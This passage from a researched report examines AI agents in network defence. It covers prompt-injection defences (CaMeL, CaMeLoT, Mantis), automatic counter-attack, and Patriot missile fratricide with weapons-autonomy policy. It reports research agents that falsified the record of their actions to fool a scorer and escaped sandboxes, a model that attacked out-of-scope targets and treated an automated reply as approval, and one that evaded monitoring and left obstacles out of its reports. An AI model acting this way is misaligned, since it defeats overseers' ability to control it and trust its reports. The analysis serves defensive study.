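Agents rarely objected, but an objection could stop a plan. One agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and its proposer dropped it. Some agents also ran experiments to help others, at the risk of failing their own tasks. To fool the automated scorer, agents developed ways to falsify the record of an agent's actions, and about 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined contained small tests of these methods.

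Nobody had told these agents to watch each other, and some could see no way to report a problem. OpenAI had also trained the research model to collaborate, and says this training sometimes rewarded improvised cooperation. It is therefore conjecture that a model assigned to monitor other agents would behave the same way. OpenAI's own experiment suggests it would not, because a model assigned to review actions flagged most of the dangerous ones. But that model reviewed old records, and the agents could not send it messages.

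Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them too, since copies of it had taken part in the attack. They saw no case of this but were not confident they would have noticed.

### Putting the limits outside the model

All these weaknesses matter less if the most important limits don't depend on a model's judgement. An ordinary program can enforce a rule such as "never send this file outside the company" no matter what the model has read or concluded.

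In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which applies this idea to prompt injection. CaMeL is one of the plan-first defences that Nasr and colleagues did not attack. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains and extends the design, using examples from a security operations centre, the team that handles an organisation's security alerts.

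Suppose an analyst asks such a system to read an alert, identify the affected computer and disconnect it from the network if it is important. CaMeL would handle the request in four steps:

1. A "privileged" model sees the analyst's request but not the alert. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the alert. It has no tools and can only fill in values that the plan asks for, such as the computer's name.
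3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan. It labels each value with where it came from and who may see it.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks a written policy and either allows or refuses the action.

If the alert contains an attacker's hidden instruction to delete some files, the files aren't deleted, because the plan has no step for deleting files and the quarantined model can't add one. The instruction might still make the quarantined model return the wrong computer's name. A policy can catch this, for example by blocking the disconnection of any computer whose name came only from the alert.

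Foerster and colleagues distinguish between these two kinds of protection. Separating the models guarantees control flow, meaning which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions. It does not guarantee that the values are true, and a false value can still send the plan down the wrong branch. Policies reduce that risk only if someone has written a suitable rule. In work like Hugging Face's log analysis, which mainly produces an account of what happened, CaMeL could stop planted text from taking over the agent's tools, but the account could still be wrong.

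#### What CaMeL costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that CaMeL stops nearly all the injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks, with "comparable task performance". That is encouraging but vague, and AgentDojo's tasks are easy to plan in advance. Foerster and colleagues found that an average CaMeL plan for them used about 5 tool calls and 4 branches.

They then tried the design on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to plan for whatever might appear. Plans grew to about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and roughly half of each plan covered situations that didn't arise. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, although some small open-source models improved by up to 19%.

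Policies are also hard to write for such agents. A rule about sending email is easy to state, but a rule about clicking is harder because the same click can log a user in or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer. Foerster and colleagues did not include policies, and found that an attacker who controls part of the screen could still steer the agent towards a branch of the plan that suited the attacker.

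Investigating a break-in is probably more like the screen tasks than like AgentDojo, because each step depends on the result of the last. That would make CaMeL less suited to open-ended investigation than to routine responses whose steps a security team already knows.

#### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL applies its policies only when the plan reaches each action. If a plan spends an hour analysing an alert and then tries to disconnect a computer without the required approval, the hour is wasted. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan first. It turns the plan into a map of every state the program could reach, and tests that map against rules such as

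$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{isolated}(h) \Rightarrow \text{approved}(h)\big),$$

where $h$ is a computer and $\mathbf{AG}$ means "in every state on every possible path". If some path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path to the planner, which can add the missing approval and try again.

CaMeLoT can also require that a plan eventually does something, such as closing every incident ticket or passing it to the response team. CaMeL has no natural way to state such a rule, because no single action breaks it. However, CaMeLoT may reject a plan that would have been safe in practice, because it treats every loop as if it might run any number of times.

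*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which considers how companies could use the design, warns that even restricted Python has features that make strong guarantees about information flow difficult. It still recommends using CaMeL alongside a sandbox. A sandbox that allows email can't distinguish a leak from a normal message, while CaMeL can check where the message's contents came from.

#### Would it have stopped OpenAI's agents?

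CaMeL would have treated the messages on the board as data, so one agent could not have given another a new assignment. But its guarantee holds only if the planner follows its owner's wishes, and many of OpenAI's agents were looking for ways around the rules before they read any messages. CaMeL's policies on their tools would still have applied. However, CaMeL needs a plan fixed in advance, which is hard to write for an open-ended test of hacking ability.

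OpenAI had limits outside the models, in the form of sandboxes and network controls, but the agents got past them. These limits shared a weak point that every agent could reach. Persuasion doesn't work on an external limit, but the limit is still software, and these agents were good at finding flaws in software. On 19 July, they also obtained credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI now requires two separate layers of network isolation around high-risk work, so one flaw should no longer be enough for agents to get out.

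### Mixed models and human approval

An easier precaution is to use a defender from a different model family than the attacker. Hugging Face did this by accident when the commercial models refused its requests and it turned to GLM-5.2, which had a different developer from the attackers' models. Hugging Face published no error rate, so we don't know whether this made its analysis more accurate.

Mixing model families can help because an input designed to fool one model often fails on another. Foerster and colleagues tested a check of this kind, but treat it as a way to improve the odds, not as a guarantee. Someone also has to vet and run a second system, the second model may be weaker, and each extra checker adds false alarms. Fixed rules complemented an AI judge well in Yang's tests, so a company that can add only one extra layer may do better to write rules.

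When a human must approve an action, planted text can't directly control the decision, although a misleading summary can still influence it. Approval also takes time. Under its new procedure, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting serious misbehaviour. Staff should then pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A response within an hour would have been soon enough to interrupt the 13-hour spread through Hugging Face's network, but only if the alert had come near the start.

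Reviewing approval requests also takes up a person's attention. If a defender had asked for confirmation once for every 100 of the 17,000 events in Hugging Face's log, it would have made 170 requests. At two minutes each, one person would need nearly six hours to review them, and would probably be approving requests without much thought by the end. In Nikolaou and colleagues' examples, approval is needed only for a serious step, disconnecting a computer.

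The rule also has to cover what happens when nobody answers. One of OpenAI's agents announced a risky step on the message board, gave the other agents about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. OpenAI is building a system that would instead end a test if the staff it has alerted don't respond quickly. That default is sensible for tests, because stopping one by mistake mostly wastes computing time. But a defender should have to wait for explicit approval before disconnecting a hospital's server.

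## Automatic counter-attack on computer networks

An AI defender that disconnects a server is acting on its owner's equipment, but some automated defences act on other people's. The table orders five responses by how far they reach, from alerting the owner's staff to acting on a stranger's computer.

| Response | If the defence is wrong | Can the owner undo it? | Whose permission is enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
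| Alert a person | Someone wastes a few minutes | Nothing to undo | The network's owner |
| Block a message or connection | A user or business partner loses access | Yes, by lifting the block | The network's owner |
| Isolate a machine | Everyone who depends on it loses a service | The connection, yes, but not the lost work | The network's owner |
| Mislead the attacker | A harmless visitor gets false information | Only if nobody has acted on it | The network's owner |
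| Act on someone else's machine | A stranger's computer may stop working or lose data | Often not | That machine's owner, or a government with legal power |

Mistakes become hard to reverse once the automatic response includes disconnecting machines from the network. An owner can reconnect a machine in seconds, but that doesn't undo the harm if a hospital ward has spent hours without its records. A company has the authority to disconnect its own machines or put decoys on them. Only the last step, counter-attack, goes beyond that authority, because it affects a machine whose owner hasn't agreed to anything and may not know that an attacker is using it.

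### A worm that repaired computers without asking

In August 2003, a worm (a program that spreads by itself) called Blaster was infecting Windows computers through a known flaw. Bekker (2003) reported in *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster* that someone had released a second worm, Welchia, which got in through the same flaw, removed Blaster and tried to download Microsoft's patch. He called Welchia an apparently misguided attempt to do good.

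The US Navy's network had escaped Blaster, but according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003), Welchia nearly halted web services on 50,000 of the Navy's computers. Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003) reports that some government agencies lost their internet connections. Captain Chris Christopher, who helped run the Navy's network, said that Welchia had acted as "an unintentional denial-of-service attack", meaning that it overwhelmed the network with traffic.

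The Navy had Microsoft's patch and was about to install it. It had been testing the patch first because earlier ones had caused problems. Welchia's author unknowingly overrode the decision to test first, and could not know how much traffic each network could bear. But the delay for testing also let Welchia in, since the patch would have kept it out.

Nicholas Weaver (2003), a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote to a security mailing list that the Navy's experience should end the argument for defensive worms. Welchia was a crude program, and a modern AI defender could check how busy a network was before repairing anything on it. But a defender deployed by an outsider would still lack information about why the owner had chosen to delay repairs.

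### The plan to fire back

In 2014, Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), described a more deliberate form of counter-attack. Wired's *Meet MonsterMind, the NSA Bot That Could Wage Cyberwar Autonomously* (2014) reports that, by his account, the NSA was developing a system to distinguish foreign attacks from normal traffic by analysing huge stores of communications records. The system would stop the attacks instantly and could also retaliate.

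Programs that automatically blocked attacks had existed for decades. MonsterMind differed in that it would counter-attack with no human involved, according to the Wired interview quoted in Reason's *New Snowden Profile in Wired Reveals New NSA Secrets Like 'MonsterMind'*. Snowden objected that attackers often route their traffic through computers in innocent countries and can fake its source. In The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, he gives the example of someone in China who makes an attack look Russian, so that the United States ends up "shooting back at a Russian hospital".

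His objection shows why firing back is harder than blocking. To block an attack, a system only has to recognise that the traffic is hostile. To fire back, it must also work out whose machine it is about to hit. If a system recognised attacks correctly 99% of the time but identified the machine responsible only 80% of the time, about one in five of its strikes against real attacks would hit the wrong target.

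The evidence about MonsterMind is thin. SecurityWeek says that Wired reviewed some of the leaked documents but admitted that details were scant, and Snowden was describing an unfinished system. The design is useful to think about, but the case can't show how such a system would perform.

### Why most automatic responses would be wrong

A defence that responds automatically will mostly respond to harmless events, even if nobody fakes the source of an attack. Suppose a network has a million events a day, ten of which are real attacks, and its detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of harmless events. The defence will respond correctly about ten times a day on average, and wrongly about 1,000 times.

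In general, if a share $\pi$ of events are attacks, and the detector catches a share $d$ of them and wrongly flags a share $f$ of everything else, the chance that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

With these numbers, just under 1% of alerts are real. Most alerts from the classifiers around chatbots are also false, but here the harm from false alerts depends on the response. If a person needs two minutes to dismiss each one, 1,000 false alerts take about 33 hours of work, or a full working day for four people. Isolating 1,000 healthy machines a day would shut down most companies. A system that counter-attacked would attack 1,000 innocent targets a day, and would still have to find the right machine for each of the ten real attacks.

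An automatic response is worth making when

$$p\,B > (1-p)\,H,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the alarm is real, $B$ is the benefit of a correct response and $H$ is the harm of a wrong one. At 1%, the benefit has to be about 100 times the harm. Sending an alert easily passes that test, and isolating an office laptop might. A strike on an unknown machine almost never would.

A detector that caught every attack would add only one correct response every ten days. Reducing false alarms would help far more, but they would have to fall to one in 100,000 harmless events before half the responses were correct.

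Adding a second check is usually the easier way to reduce wrong responses. If it confirms 99% of real attacks and only 1% of false alarms, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's, wrong responses fall from 1,000 a day to ten, and about half of the remaining responses are correct. Yang's paired AI judges often made the same mistakes, so the second check should use a different kind of evidence. An owner could let the first detector send alerts or impose short blocks, and isolate a machine only when both detect an attack.

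### Provoking the defence on purpose

All of that assumes false alarms happen by chance, but an adversary can cause them. Someone who wants to harm a company and knows roughly what its defence reacts to can make harmless machines appear to be attacking, so that the defence attacks them in return.

Better detection makes this easier. A system that catches 99% of some kind of attack will also react to nearly every convincing imitation of it. In the example above, an adversary who added 500 imitations a day and made them appear to come from the company's main supplier would trigger about 495 extra responses against that supplier. The detector's measured performance would not fall, because the imitations would match the pattern its developers trained it to recognise.

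Two automatic defences can also set each other off. If the first strikes a machine on the second one's network, the second may correctly register an attack and strike back. If each strike provokes another with probability $r$, a chain that starts with one strike has on average

$$1+r+r^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-r}$$

strikes. That is two when $r$ is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. When $r$ reaches 1, the exchange continues until a person intervenes or something breaks. The innocent Russian hospital in Snowden's example would probably end such a chain, because it has no system for striking back, but a military network might not.

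Owners can limit the damage by capping how many machines a defence may isolate in an hour, making blocks expire and exempting essential systems. In December 2026, Haigh of the British NCSC advised organisations to make sure they could isolate compromised systems while keeping critical services running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

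An adversary can exploit these limits too. Someone who knows about a cap of 20 isolations an hour can use it up with fake attacks and then begin the real one. A defence that reaches its cap should alert a person rather than just stop. An exempt server is also a good place for an intruder to hide, so it needs closer monitoring than the others.

### Turning an attacking agent's weakness against it

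Mantis, a defence against attacking AI agents, avoids some of these problems because it reacts only to visitors who explore places they have no legitimate reason to visit. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini et al., 2024) describes how it uses prompt injection, usually a threat to defenders, against the attacker. Mantis puts decoy services on the owner's network. When an AI agent attacks one, the decoy replies with instructions that the agent may follow instead of its operator's.

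The instructions can keep the agent busy on worthless tasks, which misleads the attacker and wastes the agent operator's money. They can also make the agent give the defender access to the machine it is running on. The second use puts Mantis in the last row of the table, although the software and the decoys are much the same for both. An owner who installs such a tool to waste attackers' time could therefore end up counter-attacking by changing one setting.

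Pasquini and colleagues reported that Mantis worked against more than 95% of automated attacks in their experiments, which used models from 2024 and attackers that were not trying to adapt to it. They acknowledge that its success depends on whether attackers can modify their models to ignore injected instructions. They also expect some attackers to put a person back in charge of the agent. They count this as a partial success because attacks that need people are more expensive and harder to scale.

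Later evidence on prompt injection is mixed. Nasr and colleagues broke most published defences against injection, which favours Mantis because an attacker would need such a defence to protect an agent. But some newer models resist injection much better. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Gray Swan found very large differences between models. Mantis probably still works against many cheap agents, but an attacker who has read about it can choose a model that resists it.

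The counter-attacking version also has the problem Snowden raised. An attacker may be running the agent on a computer stolen from someone else, in which case the defender would break into a victim's machine. When Hugging Face announced in July 2026 that it had been broken into, it did not yet know that the agents were OpenAI's, so any counter-attack at that point would have been against an unknown party.

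### How well agents keep to their authorised scope

An owner who lets an AI agent choose among these responses relies on it to take only the actions the owner has authorised, and only on authorised systems. The best published evidence on whether agents do this comes from tests in which testers asked them to attack simulated targets, so none of it covers agents deployed for defence.

The UK AI Security Institute gave models a security test in a simulated environment and recorded whether they attacked anything outside the test's scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people use) in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. The Institute had switched off the cyber classifiers that would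 normally block such activity.

Unclear instructions explain only part of this. When the Institute rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated targets elsewhere on the internet.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply probably wasn't written by a person. This finding matters most for defence, because requiring an agent to ask before isolating a machine gives little protection if the agent also decides what counts as approval. A separate program should block the action until a named person has approved it, much as CaMeLoT's rule does.

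The Institute's main reservation is that Astra may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. The Institute still thinks the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

Models have also gone outside their scope on the live internet. In an earlier exercise, the UK AI Security Institute ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks, with real internet access so they could download tools. Some agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. OpenAI says Sol was responsible for two such actions. The instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several they weren't, but didn't explain how they were allowed to use the open internet. This gap may have contributed to the unauthorised actions, but a defender's instructions will have gaps too.

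Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model in the Institute's cyber tests sometimes tried to cheat, which the Institute defines as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach the goal. Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests. The lower figure of 6.3% in the later simulation doesn't show that Sol improved, because it counts only completed supply-chain attacks.

By contrast, OpenAI's own tests of realistic browsing and office work found that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra was also more likely to stay within its authorised scope. Both results could be right, since a model may behave well with spreadsheets and worse when given attack tools and a hard target. Network defence is closer to the second situation, so the Institute's figure is the more relevant warning.

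#### The next two versions of Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but held it back. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company saying the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on telling users what it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when this was unsafe.

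Mint also reports that GPT-6.1 gave up less readily on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The owner of a defensive agent faces the same trade-off, because an agent that gives up easily will let intruders stay, while one that never gives up may keep looking for ways to remove them after the permitted ones have failed.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to its safety document, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model does what people intend), but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading one kind of monitoring. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores are a bad sign when the model is more capable and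 the tests are less trustworthy.

That comparison is with GPT-6, which attacked out-of-scope targets in the Institute's simulation, so it doesn't show that OpenAI has fixed the problem. The Institute's December results for GPT-6.2 on Zero Energy cover how well it can attack a network and don't include a rate of scope violations to compare with the 29.2%. Until someone repeats the simulation with GPT-6.2, an owner has little basis for trusting it with the stronger responses.

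### What the law allows

American law treats the action in the last row of the table very differently from the others. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and has no exception for victims who strike back. A company can put Mantis's decoys on its own network, but using it to enter an attacker's machine would probably break the law. Members of Congress proposed a limited exception for companies in 2017 and again in 2019, but the bill did not pass.

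The Act exempts lawfully authorised work by police and intelligence agencies, so it would not have stopped MonsterMind. The government has also become more open about using such powers. TechRadar's *Japan joins list of countries turning towards offensive cyber operations* reports that the US government, in its latest national cyber strategy, promises to use the full range of defensive and offensive cyber operations and not to confine its responses to computer networks.

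Japan instead passed a law in May 2025 that lets the police and the Self-Defence Forces, its military, enter and neutralise hostile servers before an attack does damage. The Straits Times' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats* reports that this power took effect on 1 October 2026. When officials learn of an attack, the government discusses whether to act, in the National Security Council if necessary. An independent oversight commission, headed by the former chief of a high court, then gives or refuses final permission.

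The law also lets the government collect and analyse communications data. Japan Today's *Japan to enforce cyber measures to neutralize hostile servers* notes that this partly restricts the constitutional right to secrecy of communications, which is one reason for an independent body. Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) says that the data powers don't begin until 23 November 2027. So for the first year, officers can disable a server but have less information to identify the right one. Recorded Future, a security company, also warns hosting firms that the government may act against malicious systems on their equipment, which may also hold innocent customers' data.

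Much of the value of human approval is that it prevents a system like MonsterMind from running at full speed. No commission could approve 1,000 strikes a day, so officials have to discard nearly all the false alarms before they ask for approval. Commission members can also demand evidence about who owns a server, which makes it harder for an adversary to provoke a strike by faking the source of an attack.

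Prior approval takes time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spread through much of its network in under 13 hours, and a discussion among ministers followed by a commission hearing could easily take longer. Japan's law lets officers act first and notify the commission afterwards when there is no time to ask. Attacks by AI agents will often be that urgent, so officers may skip prior approval in the cases where they have had the least time to check whose server they are targeting.

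## The Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft

Soldiers who run missile defences sometimes have about a minute to decide whether to destroy something that may not be an enemy. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot missile system twice shot down friendly aircraft. In March a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. In April Patriot fire destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. The Register (2004) reported that its pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

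The Patriot shootings are useful evidence because official investigators published their findings on how people supervised an automated weapon. But no adversary tricked Patriot's computer, and it was much simpler than the AI systems in the cases above because it applied rules that engineers had programmed.

The system also did its intended job. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. It destroyed eight and probably the ninth, and none of the nine hurt anyone.

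### From detection to launch

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry. The battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles in the early hours of 23 March, local time, when its radar picked up the Tornado. The aircraft was at about 18,000 feet and had just begun to descend towards the airfield.

Patriot's computer compared the aircraft's flight with a stored profile of anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The profile was very broad because it covered such missiles from all over the world, and the descending jet matched it. A symbol on the crew's screen showed that a missile was coming straight at them.

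The next check was IFF (identification friend or foe), in which equipment on the ground sends a coded signal and the aircraft's equipment replies automatically. The battery sent the encrypted version, Mode 4, and got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted version, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery's equipment. Even with its codes loaded, Mode 1 might not have worked as a backup, because a power failure could have disabled both modes.

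The crew then had about one minute to decide. FlightGlobal reports that the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks and fired when the aircraft was 25 km away. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from classification to destruction, but that includes the missile's flight time. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

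Much less is public about the F/A-18. The Defense Science Board says that Patriot classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other, which must have been the F/A-18, as a ballistic missile. The Board's full report is classified, and the public summary gives no timeline.

In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it. According to Fox News, the battery had mistakenly tracked the aircraft first.

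### Where the investigators put the blame

| Cause | UK Ministry of Defence, on the Tornado | Defense Science Board, on all three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Missile profile much too broad for the known threat from Iraq | Software and displays a poor match for the conditions of the war |
| Identification | Fault in the Tornado's IFF; no Mode 1 codes in the battery | Mode 4 performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises |
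| Communications | Battery's equipment still in transit, so the crew lacked the wider picture | Air defence systems did not reliably share or match their tracks |
| Procedure | Rules of engagement, aircraft routes and instructions to aircrew | Largely automatic operation; no adequate extra protection, such as safe return corridors |
| Training and trust | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system | Operators learned to trust the software |

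Neither body says the crews broke their rules. FlightGlobal calls the Tornado battery's operators newly trained and the British inquiry calls them fully trained, which can both be true. The inquiry adds that their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. It also lists the battery's "autonomous" operation as a factor, meaning that the battery was working without a direct link to its headquarters, not that a computer was firing by itself.

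The Defense Science Board criticises the automation, and SpaceNews was fair to read its summary as saying that Patriot had been given too much autonomy. But the Board thought a largely automatic design was necessary against heavy missile attacks. It objected to that design in a war where Iraq fired few missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights, more than 4,000 for each missile.

When real attacks are rare, a system with a low error rate can still be wrong in a large share of its responses, as with alarms on a computer network. Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights, but two of the eleven targets in the Board's account were friendly.

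The Board recommended more operator involvement and control. The Tornado case suggests this would not have been enough by itself, because a person did decide to fire.

### A veto without the means to judge

The crew of the battery that shot down the Tornado could have refused to fire, but they had little information to base a refusal on. They saw the symbol the computer had assigned to the aircraft and knew the aircraft had not answered, which the computer had already used in classifying it.

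Suppose that a share $p$ of alarms are real, and that an operator vetoes a share $v$ of the false ones and a share $w$ of the real ones. If $F$ is the loss from shooting down a friendly aircraft and $L$ is the loss from letting a missile through, the veto saves on average

$$(1-p)\,v\,F - p\,w\,L$$

per alarm. An operator who has no information beyond the computer's verdict can't tell the two kinds of alarm apart, so $v$ equals $w$. The veto then helps only when $(1-p)F$ is greater than $pL$, in which case the battery would do better never to fire at all. To be worth having, a veto needs an operator who stops false alarms more often than real ones. That takes both separate information, such as a picture of the surrounding air traffic, and time to look at it.

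Even a good veto can cause more deaths than it prevents. With nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft, an operator who stopped half of the mistaken shots and only 5% of the correct ones would save one aircraft on average and let through 0.45 missiles. If each missile that got through killed more than about 2.2 times as many people as the loss of an aircraft, the veto would increase total deaths. The Tornado carried two people, and a missile that hits a crowded barracks can kill many more.

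The crew had good reason to fear holding fire. FlightGlobal reports that the same battery had successfully engaged a ballistic missile the day before. A real anti-radiation missile could have destroyed the battery's radar and left the troops it was protecting exposed to further attacks.

A large attack makes the problem worse. If an operator needs 20 seconds to judge each track and 12 missiles arrive within two minutes, the operator can judge only six. A battery that waits for approval will not fire at the other six, and one that fires unless someone objects will fire at them unexamined.

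Several of the investigators' recommendations would let people make some of these decisions earlier, when they have more time. The British inquiry wanted the missile profile based on the missiles Iraq was known to have, and the RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry wanted every aircraft to test its IFF with a controller after take-off. The Defense Science Board wanted safe return corridors. These remedies are better than telling crews to trust the computer less, but they have drawbacks too. A narrow profile may miss a missile that nobody knew the enemy had, and an enemy who learns where a corridor is can send a missile down it.

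### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, nine years after the shootings, and last revised in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023), requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot.

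Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for leaving that phrase as ambiguous as it was in 2012. Some flexibility is reasonable, since nobody could closely examine every missile in a large attack. But the policy section sets no minimum time or amount of information for the operator. A crew with one minute, a symbol on a screen and training to trust it could arguably meet the standard. The directive's rules on displays come closer to addressing the problem. They require displays that trained operators can readily understand and that show clearly what the system will do by itself.

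The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get further operator input before continuing. This limit is valuable for a weapon that travels in search of targets, but it would have done little to protect the Tornado, which Patriot hit promptly and well within range.

The directive generally requires three senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and requires approval from three again before use. It exempts some defences from this review, including operator-supervised systems that protect bases and crewed vehicles or ships from sudden or overwhelming attacks. A battery like Patriot would probably qualify. It would still have to meet the design and testing rules, but the exemption lets defences skip the most senior review even when they leave operators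 the least time to think. The directive doesn't cover cyber systems, so it wouldn't apply to an automatic counter-attack on a computer network.

#### Testing against an opponent who adapts

The directive requires tests to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected under realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and take practical countermeasures. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences, most of which their developers had tested to a less strict standard. The directive also requires a new senior review of an approved weapon if there is a substantial change in the countermeasures it is likely to face.

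Rare mistakes are very hard to test for. By the rule of three, testers would need about 60,000 realistic test flights without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that a battery would misidentify fewer than one friendly flight in 20,000. That is roughly one and a half times the number of coalition flights in the 2003 war. Testers therefore have to rely heavily on simulation, which covers only the conditions someone thought to include, and an adaptive adversary will look for conditions that were left out.

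Testing also helps only if someone fixes the problems it finds. The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 had performed badly in many training exercises before the war, and that the board was puzzled why nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

#### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) asks for AI systems that are reliable, controllable and respectful of the chain of command. It also calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary in a letter about the risks of a hasty rewrite, particularly one that shortened testing or limited human judgement.

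The deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new version, so the 2023 text is still the latest public one.

Another change suggests that policy is moving toward less direct human control. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The new text envisages AI that "initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas previously a human would initiate them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true if the doctrine describes future systems and the official was describing current ones.

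Defence secretary Pete Hegseth also signed a memo on 28 September to speed up approval of defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* says that commanders must now weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a defence, and that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memo leaves the rules on operational use unchanged. Hegseth is right to count delay as a risk, since soldiers without a defence may die. But if only refusals need a signed explanation, officials have a reason to approve doubtful systems.

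### A simple monitor for a complex controller

Engineers can use run-time assurance to enforce some limits without relying on the operator to react quickly or the main computer to choose correctly. A complex controller runs the machine most of the time while a much simpler monitor checks a few measurements. If the machine gets too close to a boundary, the monitor switches control to a simple backup. Engineers verify the monitor and the backup separately, and don't have to prove that the complex controller, which may be a large neural network, always behaves well.

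Suppose that a drone must never fly below a height $h_{\min}$. The monitor switches to a backup that levels the drone out as soon as

$$h-h_{\min}\;\le\; v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2a}+m.$$

Here $h$ is the drone's height, $\tau$ is the delay before the backup takes effect, $v$ is the fastest descent the drone could reach during that delay, $a$ is the upward acceleration the backup can provide, and $m$ is a margin for measurement errors. The first term on the right is the most height the drone can lose during the delay, and the second is the most it can lose while levelling out.

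Suppose a drone must stay above 100 metres and is descending at 20 metres a second. If the backup can slow the descent by 5 metres per second squared after a half-second delay, the drone falls 10 metres during the delay and 40 metres while braking. Adding a 10-metre margin gives 60 metres, so the monitor takes over at 160 metres. At 40 metres a second, it has to take over at 290 metres. If those numbers are right, the drone stays above the floor even if an adversary has completely fooled the main controller. However, the backup sometimes interrupts a descent that the controller would have ended safely.

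The same method could enforce some limits on a missile battery. A monitor could block launches outside a set area, after a set time or into a safe return corridor. If the Tornado's route had been such a corridor and the monitor had its coordinates, the monitor could have blocked the launch however the computer classified the aircraft.

A monitor could not have checked whether the Tornado was hostile, because no instrument measures hostility. Engineers would have had to use measurable criteria instead, such as speed, angle of descent and failure to answer IFF. The Tornado met all such criteria in Patriot's computer, so a monitor programmed with them would also have approved the launch. Perfect verification would have shown only that the monitor applied the criteria correctly, not that they identified hostile aircraft.

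A battery also has no safe backup action when the monitor is unsure. A drone with enough height can nearly always level out safely, but a battery can safely hold fire only if the target is friendly, and firing risks shooting down a friendly aircraft. Passing the decision to a person would return it to a crew with about a minute to decide.

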